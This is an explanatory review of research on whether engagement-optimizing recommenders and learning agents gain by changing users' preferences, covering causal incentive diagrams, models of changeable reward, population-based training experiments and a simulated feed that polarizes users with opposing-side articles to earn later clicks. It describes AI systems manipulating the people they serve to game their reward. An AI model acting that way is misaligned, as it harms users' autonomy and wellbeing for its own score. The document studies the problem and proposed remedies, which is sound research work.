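# Evidence that optimizing AI systems shift the preferences of the people they serve

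## What counts as an AI system shifting someone's preferences?

Many online services use software to decide what each person sees next, and they tune it to raise some measure of use or approval. The software can score better by finding out what people want and supplying it, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same two possibilities for software that predicts what users will click. Such software can do better by improving its predictions or by making users easier to predict. Researchers have looked for these preference changes in mathematical models, in simulations, and among people who use real feeds and chatbots.

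Take a woman who joins a short-video app in January. She watches cooking clips, and running bores her. By December most of what she watches is about marathon training, and she wants to spend her Saturdays on long runs. Several things could have happened:

- The feed learned her taste. She would have enjoyed running videos in January too, and the software needed some months to find that out.
- She would have changed anyway, because a friend took up running.
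- Her beliefs changed. She always wanted to stay healthy, and she now thinks that running is a good way to do it.
- The feed changed her taste. She wants something that she would not have come to want with a different feed, or with none.

The app's viewing records could look the same in all four cases.

### Preferences, beliefs and clicks

A preference is what a person wants or values, a belief is what they think is true, and behaviour is what they do, such as clicking, watching to the end or scrolling past. Platforms mostly record behaviour. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) criticises research because it often uses behaviour as a proxy for preferences and values.

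What people do can differ from what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be making a mistake, since the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. They model a person as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. That definition is open to dispute, but if we accept it, a feed that gets someone to watch on impulse for another hour has changed her behaviour without changing her preferences. Even when someone watches a video to the end, it is hard to tell why. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that people finish videos because they enjoy them, are frightened by them, or are checking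 whether the content is true.

Beliefs also complicate the question, because a change in what the woman believes can affect her clicks in the same way as a change in what she cares about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the appeal of a running video equals the chance she gives running of improving her health, multiplied by how much she cares about her health. In January she puts the chance at 0.2 and her concern is 10, so the appeal is 2. By December the appeal has risen to 8. She would click on the same videos whether she now puts the chance at 0.8 and cares as much as before (0.8 × 10) or still puts it at 0.2 and cares four times as much (0.2 × 40).

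Economists call the difficulty of inferring preferences from choices the identification problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for doing this and report that choices alone do not determine both preferences and beliefs, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Analysts get a single answer by making assumptions, for instance that people's beliefs match the true odds. A model can then fit every observed choice and still get the preferences wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found that because people may have false beliefs and ordinary biases, several sets of preferences can often explain the same few actions.

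In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) state how they assume choices relate to preferences. They represent a user's preferences as a hidden list of numbers, *u*, and each item as a matching list, *x*. The item's value to the user is *u · x*, the sum of the entries multiplied pair by pair. Leaving aside how common each item is in the feed, the chance that she picks an item is proportional to exp(β *u · x*), where a larger β means she more consistently picks the items she values most. Software needs some link like this to estimate *u* from choices rather than only predict more choices.

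Experiments can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in preferences, which passive records cannot do. Suppose a doctor whom the woman trusts persuades her that the chance is 0.2. The appeal drops back to 2 if only her beliefs had changed, but stays at 8 if she has come to care more about her health.

The distinction between changing beliefs and changing preferences is less clear when the beliefs are about one's own tastes, which people revise by trying things. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn what they like from what they have already consumed. These consumers make the shifting, inconsistent judgments that psychologists often read as signs that people construct their preferences as they go. If the woman would have liked running all along and found out through the feed, the feed changed what she believed about herself. It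 still had considerable power over her, because some patterns of exposure help people discover a taste and others keep them mistaken about it.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) group preferences, beliefs and emotions together as a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what a system does. So a theorem about influence on cognitive states may be about beliefs or moods in a given application, rather than preferences.

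### How a feed chooses

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as posts, videos or products, each user sees. These systems steer much of what people consume. Recommendations on Netflix's homepage accounted for 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video apps chooses what to show. When a user opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how long she would watch and whether she would like or share it, using a long list of numbers that summarizes her past viewing. It combines these predictions into a score, weighted to reflect the company's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 top-scoring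 videos to her phone. Viewing time, likes and shares are all forms of engagement, or measured use, and the company's income from advertising, gifts and sales depends on engagement. What the user watches becomes data for later recommendations, so the system learns from behaviour it helped to produce.

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In a feed, it is usually engagement. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which videos to show a user with a particular history at a particular hour.

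A system's horizon is how far into the future it is trained to maximize rewards. Imagine that a stand-alone clip would hold the woman for six minutes and bring nothing later, while the first episode of a serial would hold her for four minutes today and bring ten more tomorrow. A myopic system, which counts only the next reward, shows the clip. A system with a two-day horizon shows the serial, because it brings 14 minutes in total. Nobody's taste changes in this example, but the same reasoning applies to any action that loses a little watch time now and gains more later, and making a user fonder of whatever the app has in stock is one such action. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but in 2022 Carroll and colleagues described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend.

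### Influence, gain, and influence because of gain

People who worry about feeds tend to conflate three claims: that a system influences people, that influencing them would help it meet its objective, and that it influences them because doing so helps. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

To show influence, researchers need a controlled experiment. They assign people to different feeds at random and compare them afterwards, so the friend who took up running is as likely to turn up in one group as in the other. But randomization doesn't show whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in preference. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which, for a random tenth of its users, the Chinese app gave a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Fewer than one in five of these users received such a video, but the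 group's late-night use rose by 14.75% relative to the other users during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

The campaign caused the rise, but it is much less clear that it changed what anybody wanted. Luo and colleagues separated what the feed offered from how often people watched what it offered. The feed's offerings moved towards subjects close to celebrity entertainment. People also became more likely to watch what they were offered, but this increase covered almost all subjects and was not concentrated on celebrities. On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that the campaign revealed an existing taste that the feed had been underserving, and the feed adjusted. The experiment could not rule out that the celebrities made people like the app more as a whole, and it measured only use. A test for a preference shift would also have to ask people what they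 want, or give both groups the same choice somewhere outside the feed.

To determine whether a system would gain from changing users' preferences, an analyst compares the highest total reward a policy can reach by changing them with the highest it can reach by leaving them alone. If changing them scores higher, there is an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues prove that such an incentive arises under weak conditions once the horizon is long enough. The analysis requires assumptions about how people respond to what they see. It can identify an incentive even if nobody's preferences have actually changed, and the system may never find the higher-scoring strategy.

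The claim that a system influences people *because* the influence brings a gain is the hardest to support. A feed that shows the newest posts first has no reward to maximize, but it could still shift a user's interest from cooking to running if her friends post about running. If runners also happen to spend longer on the app, the company gains from the shift, but that gain didn't cause it. A comparison with the same system trained without the gain would support the claim if the shift were smaller in that version. The claim requires that training favoured certain actions because they raised the system's reward by changing users, but it doesn't require the software to have a plan.

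Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages. An incentive is *present* when a behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* when a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour, and *pursued* when the learner actually does it. In their simulated news feed, putting an article at the top always increases the user's interest in its topic. Interests therefore drift whatever the recommender does, so drift alone doesn't show that the recommender is pursuing an incentive. To account for this, they trained the same recommender with and without an extra layer of training that repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring versions with copies of the best. They scored both on accuracy and attributed only the additional drift to the incentive.

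### Changed people or different people

The average preference on a platform can change even if no individual's preference does. Suppose 100 users rate their interest in running from 0 to 10. Fifty are cooks who say 2 and fifty are runners who say 8, so the average is 5.

Suppose the feed makes the cooks a little more interested in running, and the following year each of them says 4. The average rises to 6 because of individual change. Now suppose instead that nobody's interest changes, but half the cooks get tired of running videos and delete the app. The 25 remaining cooks still say 2 and the 50 runners still say 8, so the average is again 6, this time because of population change, a shift in who is being served.

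A change in who uses a recommender can raise its score just as much as a change in what its users prefer. Krueger and colleagues mention a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. The recommender's score goes up, although it may not have radicalized any readers. Following the same people over time, as Lerman recommends for tracking preferences, separates the two kinds of change, but only if researchers also keep track of those who leave. If the users who leave are the ones whose preferences the feed didn't shift, looking only at those who remain will make the feed seem more persuasive than it was.

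### Compared with what?

Suppose the woman's own interest in running rose from 2 in January to 8 in December. Measured against her January preferences, that is a shift of 6. But if her friend would have brought her to 6 without the app, the feed accounts for only 2 of those points. If she had instead stayed at 2 all year while using the app, the feed would have held her back by 4, even though she would show no change from January.

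A preference shift is a difference between the preferences a person comes to have under a system and those she would have had under a stated alternative, called the baseline. Choosing a baseline is difficult, partly because no one can observe what her preferences would have been under it.

A shift in preferences is not bad in itself. A good music teacher leaves her pupils wanting to hear string quartets they would once have switched off, which is much of the point of the lessons. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and they distinguish removing a system's incentive to change preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. A music app rewarded for preserving preferences would score best if the pupils never came to like the quartets.

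## Why would a system rewarded for pleasing people gain by changing them?

A feed that counts later rewards could gain by choosing videos partly for how they change users' tastes, because what users click next month depends partly on what they like then. Researchers have made this argument with causal diagrams, which require few assumptions, and with a numerical model, which requires more assumptions but supports stronger conclusions.

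### From a recommendation to a later click

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find a system's possible incentives using a drawing called a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the system's decision, a circle for a fact about the world, and a diamond for reward. An arrow into a decision marks something the system knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

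*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents such a diagram for a news or social media feed. The first version contains only what the software records. Its "state" is a tally of recent behaviour, such as clicks in each category over the past hour, six hours and day. A recommendation changes the tally, and the change in the tally determines the reward. This version leaves out the user, so it cannot show recommendations influencing them.

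A thought experiment persuaded Kasirzadeh and Evans that the diagram needed a circle for the user's hidden interests. Two students have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The software's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click if it now recommends an article on federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore drew an arrow from the user's hidden interests to the next tally of clicks. They drew another from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read may change what interests them. They use "interests", "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so the circle covers more than preferences.

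In the finished diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. The designers intended the first, in which the user clicks on what she is shown and the system is rewarded. The second works by changing the user's interests. A marathon video on Monday leaves her a little more interested in running, so she clicks on Wednesday's running video, and that click brings a reward.

Everitt and colleagues use the term *instrumental control incentive* for a system's opportunity to affect its reward through some variable, here the user's interests. The test holds fixed everything the system shows the user, but replaces her interests with those she would have had after a different recommendation. The system has the incentive if this replacement changes the expected reward under every policy that earns the highest possible reward. In symbols, the condition is E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U], given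 what the system knows when it decides, where U is the reward, X is the user's interests, and X_d is the interests she would have had after recommendation d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer who watches a marathon video on Monday has a 0.6 probability of clicking on a running video on Wednesday. If she had watched a cooking video on Monday instead, her interests on Wednesday would have been different, and the probability would have been 0.4. Wednesday's video is the same in both cases, so the 0.2 difference is due entirely to the difference in her interests.

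Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. Here, "admits" means only that some set of numbers compatible with the arrows would produce the incentive. The arrows don't show how strong an effect is, so a video that barely alters anyone's interests gets the same arrow as one that transforms them.

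The theorem is more decisive when there is no chain, because the incentive is then impossible whatever the numbers are. Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking the chain by rewarding a feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make, instead of the clicks it actually gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that such a feed would serve people badly if they developed a new interest on their own and the model wasn't updated.

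A system may also have a strong incentive to get people watching and more than one equally good way to do it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who likes either comedy or drama and watches anything that matches her taste or is addictive. A feed that learns and serves her taste earns the maximum reward, but so does one that shows only addictive videos, so the reward alone is not enough to predict which policy training will produce. The addictive videos in this example get her to watch whatever her taste is, without changing it, but a policy that changes a user's taste could likewise earn as much as one that serves it.

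### From an incentive to behaviour

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender could increase its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden interests. In their terms, a recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A recommender can exploit tampering only if it is learnable, but may never learn to do so.

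The comparison with an imaginary world is slightly too broad a test of whether a system influences people because it gains from doing so. Suppose a feed holds back a gory clip because the clip would put the user off a whole category of videos. The feed would have shown the clip in a world where videos had no such effect, so it meets the definition of exploiting tampering, even though it only avoided changing her preferences.

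Krueger and colleagues distinguish between present, revealed and pursued incentives, using the example of a recommender that could improve its accuracy by driving some users away. The incentive is present if some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden if training doesn't account for how the recommender's choices affect who comes back. An extra layer of training that copies the best-scoring versions of the recommender may reveal it, because a version that has driven off unpredictable users will score better. Even then, the recommender may not pursue the incentive, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard, or changing the interests of those who stay may improve accuracy more.

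If a recommender doesn't change its users' preferences, it is hard to tell why. Training may not have revealed the incentive to change them, or the recommender may have had too little capacity, too little training or an unlucky run. Krueger and colleagues therefore built test problems so simple that they could expect any learner to pursue an incentive once training revealed it.

Ward and colleagues offer a way to test whether changing people was part of a system's reason for acting as it did. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, a man might burn down his garage for the insurance money and destroy a neighbour's car in the fire. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway, but he did not intend to destroy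 the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The same test applies to the woman whose feed filled up with marathon training. The feed would be retrained with her interest in running fixed at its December level, so that nothing it showed her could change that interest. If the retrained feed no longer showed her marathon videos in the spring, the original feed showed them at least partly because they would raise her interest. If it still showed them, the immediate clicks were enough to explain why they were there.

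### When the person's own judgement changes

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, the user is part of the environment in which the software operates, and the rule for computing the reward never changes, so a click is worth the same in December as in January. Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead model the same situation by treating the user's evaluation of each action as the reward and allowing the system's actions to change how she evaluates actions.

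Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each action. Their model replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state the person might be in. Each action can move the person from one cognitive state to another, so the same video can score badly in one state and well in the next.

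Someone then has to decide which version of the person scores each step. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning in effect use the current version, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. If R₀ is how she scores actions at the first step, R₁ at the second and R₂ at the third, the system maximizes R₀(first action) + R₁(second action) + R₂(third action), and so on. Carroll and colleagues call this sum real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare.

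Their main example concerns a man, Bob, and a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist from the next step on. Doing nothing keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, he scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. Once influenced, he scores them at 100 and −100.

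| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over H steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one earns a reward of 100 × (H − 2), while leaving him alone earns 10 × H. Influencing him is therefore the better choice only for a system that looks at least three steps ahead. A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal in this example at every horizon, but these rewards and the paper's main text contradict it.

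If Bob objected more strongly at first, he would only delay the result. Even if the penalty for the first conspiracy theory were 10,000 points instead of 100, influencing him would still earn a higher total score at a horizon of 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues consider letting natural Bob's objection grow with the horizon so that influence never earns more, but influenced Bob could then inflate his scores in response, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

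These totals may not measure anything good for Bob, since adding them up assumes that the old Bob and the new Bob score on the same scale. But the incentive exists either way, because a feed trained on clicks adds up the clicks of both.

The payoffs alone also don't determine whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same payoffs, in which an exercise app can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She hates the nudge, but after working out she feels energized and is glad of the nudges. Many people who would object to what happens to Bob would be happy for the app to nudge Diana.

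### Why a long horizon repays the cost

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result, which they call Theorem 1. It covers cases that meet the following conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The person has two possible ways of scoring and starts with the original one.
- She changes only if the system takes a particular "influence action" in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
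- Once changed, she never changes back.

Suppose some policy can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without ever changing her. Then, whenever the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change her.

The proof considers a system that spends a fixed number of steps reaching the right state and influencing the person, then follows the higher-reward policy. The reward lost in those early steps is fixed, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, and the system's average reward approaches r_new. Its total lead over any policy that leaves the person alone eventually exceeds ε times the number of steps. Because there are finitely many such policies, the influencing policy beats all of them over a long enough horizon.

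In simple cases, the number of further steps needed to break even is the initial loss divided by the later gain per step. The system loses 110 points on the first conspiracy theory, because Bob gives −100 when he would have given 10. It gains 90 points on each later one, so it needs 110 ÷ 90, or about 1.2, further steps to recover the loss, and it is ahead on the third step.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he changes back if the system does nothing, but the table shows that the incentive exists there too. The theorem also doesn't identify the source of the extra reward. If the step that changed a user also unlocked a larger catalogue, the whole gain might come from the catalogue rather than her new preferences.

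### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Building systems that don't look ahead removes the incentive to change the user in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues offer clickbait as a case where this fails. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than an honest news story, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the feed, so she engages less afterward. Suppose an honest story earns 5 points for engagement. Clickbait earns 8 from a user who still trusts the feed, but after that even honest stories earn only 1. A system that counts only one step shows her clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A system that counts two steps starts with honest news, because two honest stories earn 10, while clickbait followed by an honest story earns 9.

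A system with a longer horizon and a fixed end date would still show honest news only until the last step, then switch to clickbait because it has no later engagement to lose. A system that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, never reaches a last step, so it keeps showing honest news.

Bob's system gains from changing him, whereas the clickbait feed gains from a single click and would do better if the user stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues count both as incentives for influence because their definition covers any case where every best policy leaves the person's way of scoring different from what it would have been had the system done nothing, even as a side effect. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, a feed that counts only the present click has no incentive to control the user's later trust, because that trust doesn't affect any reward the feed counts.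 Trust in a feed is also closer to a belief about it than to a preference. The example therefore shows that a short-sighted system can change people for the worse, but it is doubtful that such a system gains by changing them.

*Constructive Alignment* describes a similar side effect that would involve preferences more directly.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a feed that optimizes for immediate enjoyment and so shows people more and more short, fast clips. These clips may shorten their attention spans and make them less interested in longer material.

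However, a system that looks only one step ahead (a horizon of one) can gain from changing someone if the person gives the score after the change. In the table above, Bob scores each step using the preferences he had when it began. If he scored it at the end of the step instead, the system could show him one conspiracy theory and get 100 from the influenced Bob, compared with 10 from the natural Bob for doing nothing.

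It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's recommender as of 2016, which chose videos one at a time, each for the watch time it was likely to bring over the whole session. Engineers typically retrain such a system on data from its own recommendations. Each retraining improves its estimate of what a video leads to later, given how the system now behaves, and the improved estimate changes what it shows next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the estimates become accurate enough, this loop arrives at the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. They add that the effect may be weaker because estimates are often poor, users and catalogues keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder the results.

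YouTube explored optimizing over longer horizons partly to get away from clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But they warn that a system able to plan further ahead might also discover how to build addictive habits, which a system with a short horizon could not do on purpose. They leave open whether real recommenders find such strategies.

### What the argument takes for granted

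A system can gain in the way Bob's does only if some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If an app could keep a cook and a runner each engaged for 40 minutes a day, it would gain nothing by turning one into the other, and would waste whatever effort the conversion took. Real catalogues are unlikely to serve every taste equally well. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case a feed could gain by showing posts that provoke emotion. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it.

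"Easier to satisfy" here means only that the person gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a woman scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers being left alone by the same margin. But over three steps, leaving her alone yields a total of 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore gains by acting against a preference she never loses, because influencing her raises her scores for both options.

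The new preference also has to stay rewarding for the system. In another constructed case, influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the person's enthusiasm fades. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step, and the system has to stick with whichever course it starts on. Influence earns more in total only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because the long-run average reward is lower after the change than without it. Fads may well follow this pattern, in which case a system with a very long horizon would have less reason to start one than a system with a medium horizon.

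The argument also requires that the system can change people and that the changes last. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw an arrow from recommendations to interests because such an effect is plausible, but they don't model how it works. Carroll and colleagues assume that the effect is known and certain. Uncertainty alone weakens the argument little, since frequent failed attempts only increase the initial loss. Whether people change back matters more. Suppose Bob changed back after scoring a single conspiracy theory at 100, so that the system had to take the initial loss of 100 again each time. Every two-step cycle would then total zero, against 20 for leaving him alone, and influence would not be worthwhile over any horizon. If he changed back after two such steps, each three-step cycle would total 100, against 30. A modest difference in how long a change lasts can therefore determine whether the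 incentive exists, and only evidence about people can show how long changes last.

Finally, training has to give the system credit for the later reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. Many learning systems discount the future, multiplying a reward by some factor below 1 for every step of delay. With Bob's rewards and no end date, influence increases the total discounted reward only if that factor is above 0.55. A system with a factor above 0.55 may still not learn this. To learn that showing the first conspiracy theory leads to more reward, it has to show one despite the immediate loss, keep showing them long enough for the gains to arrive, and connect those gains to the step that made them possible.

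## Do learning algorithms discover this strategy in simulations?

A system can gain by changing people only if it finds a strategy that loses reward at first and earns it back later. Researchers can use simulations to check whether training finds such strategies, because they write the rules for how users respond and can work out the best strategy. They can also run thousands of rounds without affecting real people. But simulated users change only in the ways their designers allow.

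### A bad guess that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues started with a test without users. At each step a learner guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and loses points according to the squared error of each guess. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

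Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on y₂ and removes all of y₁'s variance at the next step. Suppose y₁ normally has a variance of 1, as y₂ does. A learner that always guesses zero has an average total error of 2 per step. One that always guesses just above 0.5 for y₂ has an average total error of about 2.25 on the first step and 1.25 on every step afterward. It reduces its error by changing what it has to predict, which Krueger and colleagues count as failing the test.

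Ordinary training passes the test. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For y₂ that direction is, on average, towards zero, and the calculation doesn't include the benefit at the next step.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and compares their scores after a fixed number of steps. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each learner learns. With large populations, learners trained this way often failed. A learner whose guess for y₂ happens to be above 0.5 has an easier y₁ and a better score at the comparison, so its copies spread.

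Both versions used the same performance measure. A company that added such a layer to tune its recommender could therefore start rewarding a strategy that its old training had not rewarded, even if it kept the same measure.

### Playing against one's own last move

A second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. Whatever the other player does, each player does better by defecting, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. In this version, a single agent plays against its own previous move.

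| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the agent's reward in the current round and lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's horizon to one round, so it should defect. They treat frequent cooperation as a failure because the agent is giving up reward now for a better position later. A feed does the same if it shows a user something she dislikes until she comes to like it.

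Agents trained without population-based training almost always defected, while those trained with it often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the comparisons were frequent.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer layer compared agents after every round, so it doesn't depend on the outer layer having a longer horizon than the agents. Krueger and colleagues give the example of five agents that all cooperate and score 0. If one starts defecting, it scores 0.5, and the copying step turns another agent into a defector. In the next round the new defector scores 0.5, but the original one falls to −0.5. By the round after that, both defectors score −0.5 while the three cooperators score 0, so the copying step starts turning defectors back into cooperators. Selection can favour cooperation even though it compares scores from only one round, because an agent's current habit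 is a good guide to its previous move.

Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They gave the agent a one-round horizon and no outer layer. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

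This is weaker evidence than the results with population-based training. The failures occurred only when the agent started with one made-up memory of defecting after a defection and began as though it had just cooperated. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. Still, the runs show that setting a system's horizon to one step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

### Moving the learners around

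Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and keep moving the learners between copies. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, another learner gets the benefit because the first has since been moved to a different copy. Under population-based training, this also puts the first learner at a disadvantage by raising a competitor's score.

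For a feed, the equivalent would be to rotate several versions of the recommender among separate groups of users. A version that increased one group's interest in running on Monday would be serving a different group on Wednesday.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in any run.

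### A news feed whose users drift anyway

Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article that user will click and uses the prediction to choose the top article. The user type then becomes slightly more interested in the top article's topic (individual change) and more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article appealed to it (population change).

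The experiment included 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random starting conditions. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner. Users' interests also drifted earlier, faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

These users drift by design, so only the additional drift under population-based training counts as evidence. Even that may be a side effect of faster learning, because a recommender that learns faster will sooner show people what they already like, which in this simulation strengthens their interest in it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training, and above 60% it produced more. This makes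 faster learning a less convincing explanation for the whole difference, but it doesn't rule it out. Drift itself makes users easier to predict, so two recommenders may be equally accurate for different reasons.

The result also depends on how the simulated world works. The pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests. In the main runs, the rate set for changes in loyalty was ten times the rate set for changes in interests, although the two rates work differently and aren't directly comparable. The simulated recommender also isn't penalized for losing users, whereas a real company would notice the missing customers. Another user always arrives at the next step and the score counts only accuracy, so a feed that drives away nine of its ten user types can still get an excellent score.

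Context swapping did not help here. It made no noticeable difference to the drift when combined with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the environment diverge. Once one copy is full of sports fans and another of people who follow politics, a learner that moves between them needs to behave differently in each. Real groups of users would differ from the start, so the same difficulty would probably arise.

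### Showing people the other side first

The recommender in that news feed only predicts clicks, and any advantage from changing users comes through the outer layer. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a recommender trained directly for long-term engagement with reinforcement learning. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earns 1 point per click. It isn't given the user's politics. Its only inputs are how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

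There are five kinds of user, each with a starting probability of clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75 so that nobody would click on everything from their own side. They based the rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing political views on social media can make people more polarized.

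A rough calculation shows why this rule creates an influence incentive. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the own-side probability by 1.1, a number invented for this example. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles yields an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Starting with seven right-wing articles yields only 0.7 expected clicks from those seven, but it raises her probability of clicking on left-wing articles to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, then yield 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of about 18. With only ten recommendations, the best plan of this kind gains less than a tenth of a click over showing her only left-wing articles.

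Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning and then ran the finished policy 10,000 times on each kind of user. With left-wing users it went through three overlapping phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed her politics.
- In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although she was unlikely to click on them.
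- In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click on than at the start.

The strategy for right-wing users was the same, with left and right reversed. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not part of the training, such as an "extremely left" user who starts with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.05 for the other two sources.

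Unlike left-wing and right-wing users, centrists were shown what they already liked, with no phase of unpopular articles. The polarization rule doesn't apply to centrists, so nothing the recommender showed them could change their click probabilities. This makes them a useful comparison group, because the same algorithm, trained for the same reward, gave up early clicks only with users whose later clicks could make up for them. Within this simulation, that is good evidence for the hardest of the three claims, that a system influences people because it gains by doing so.

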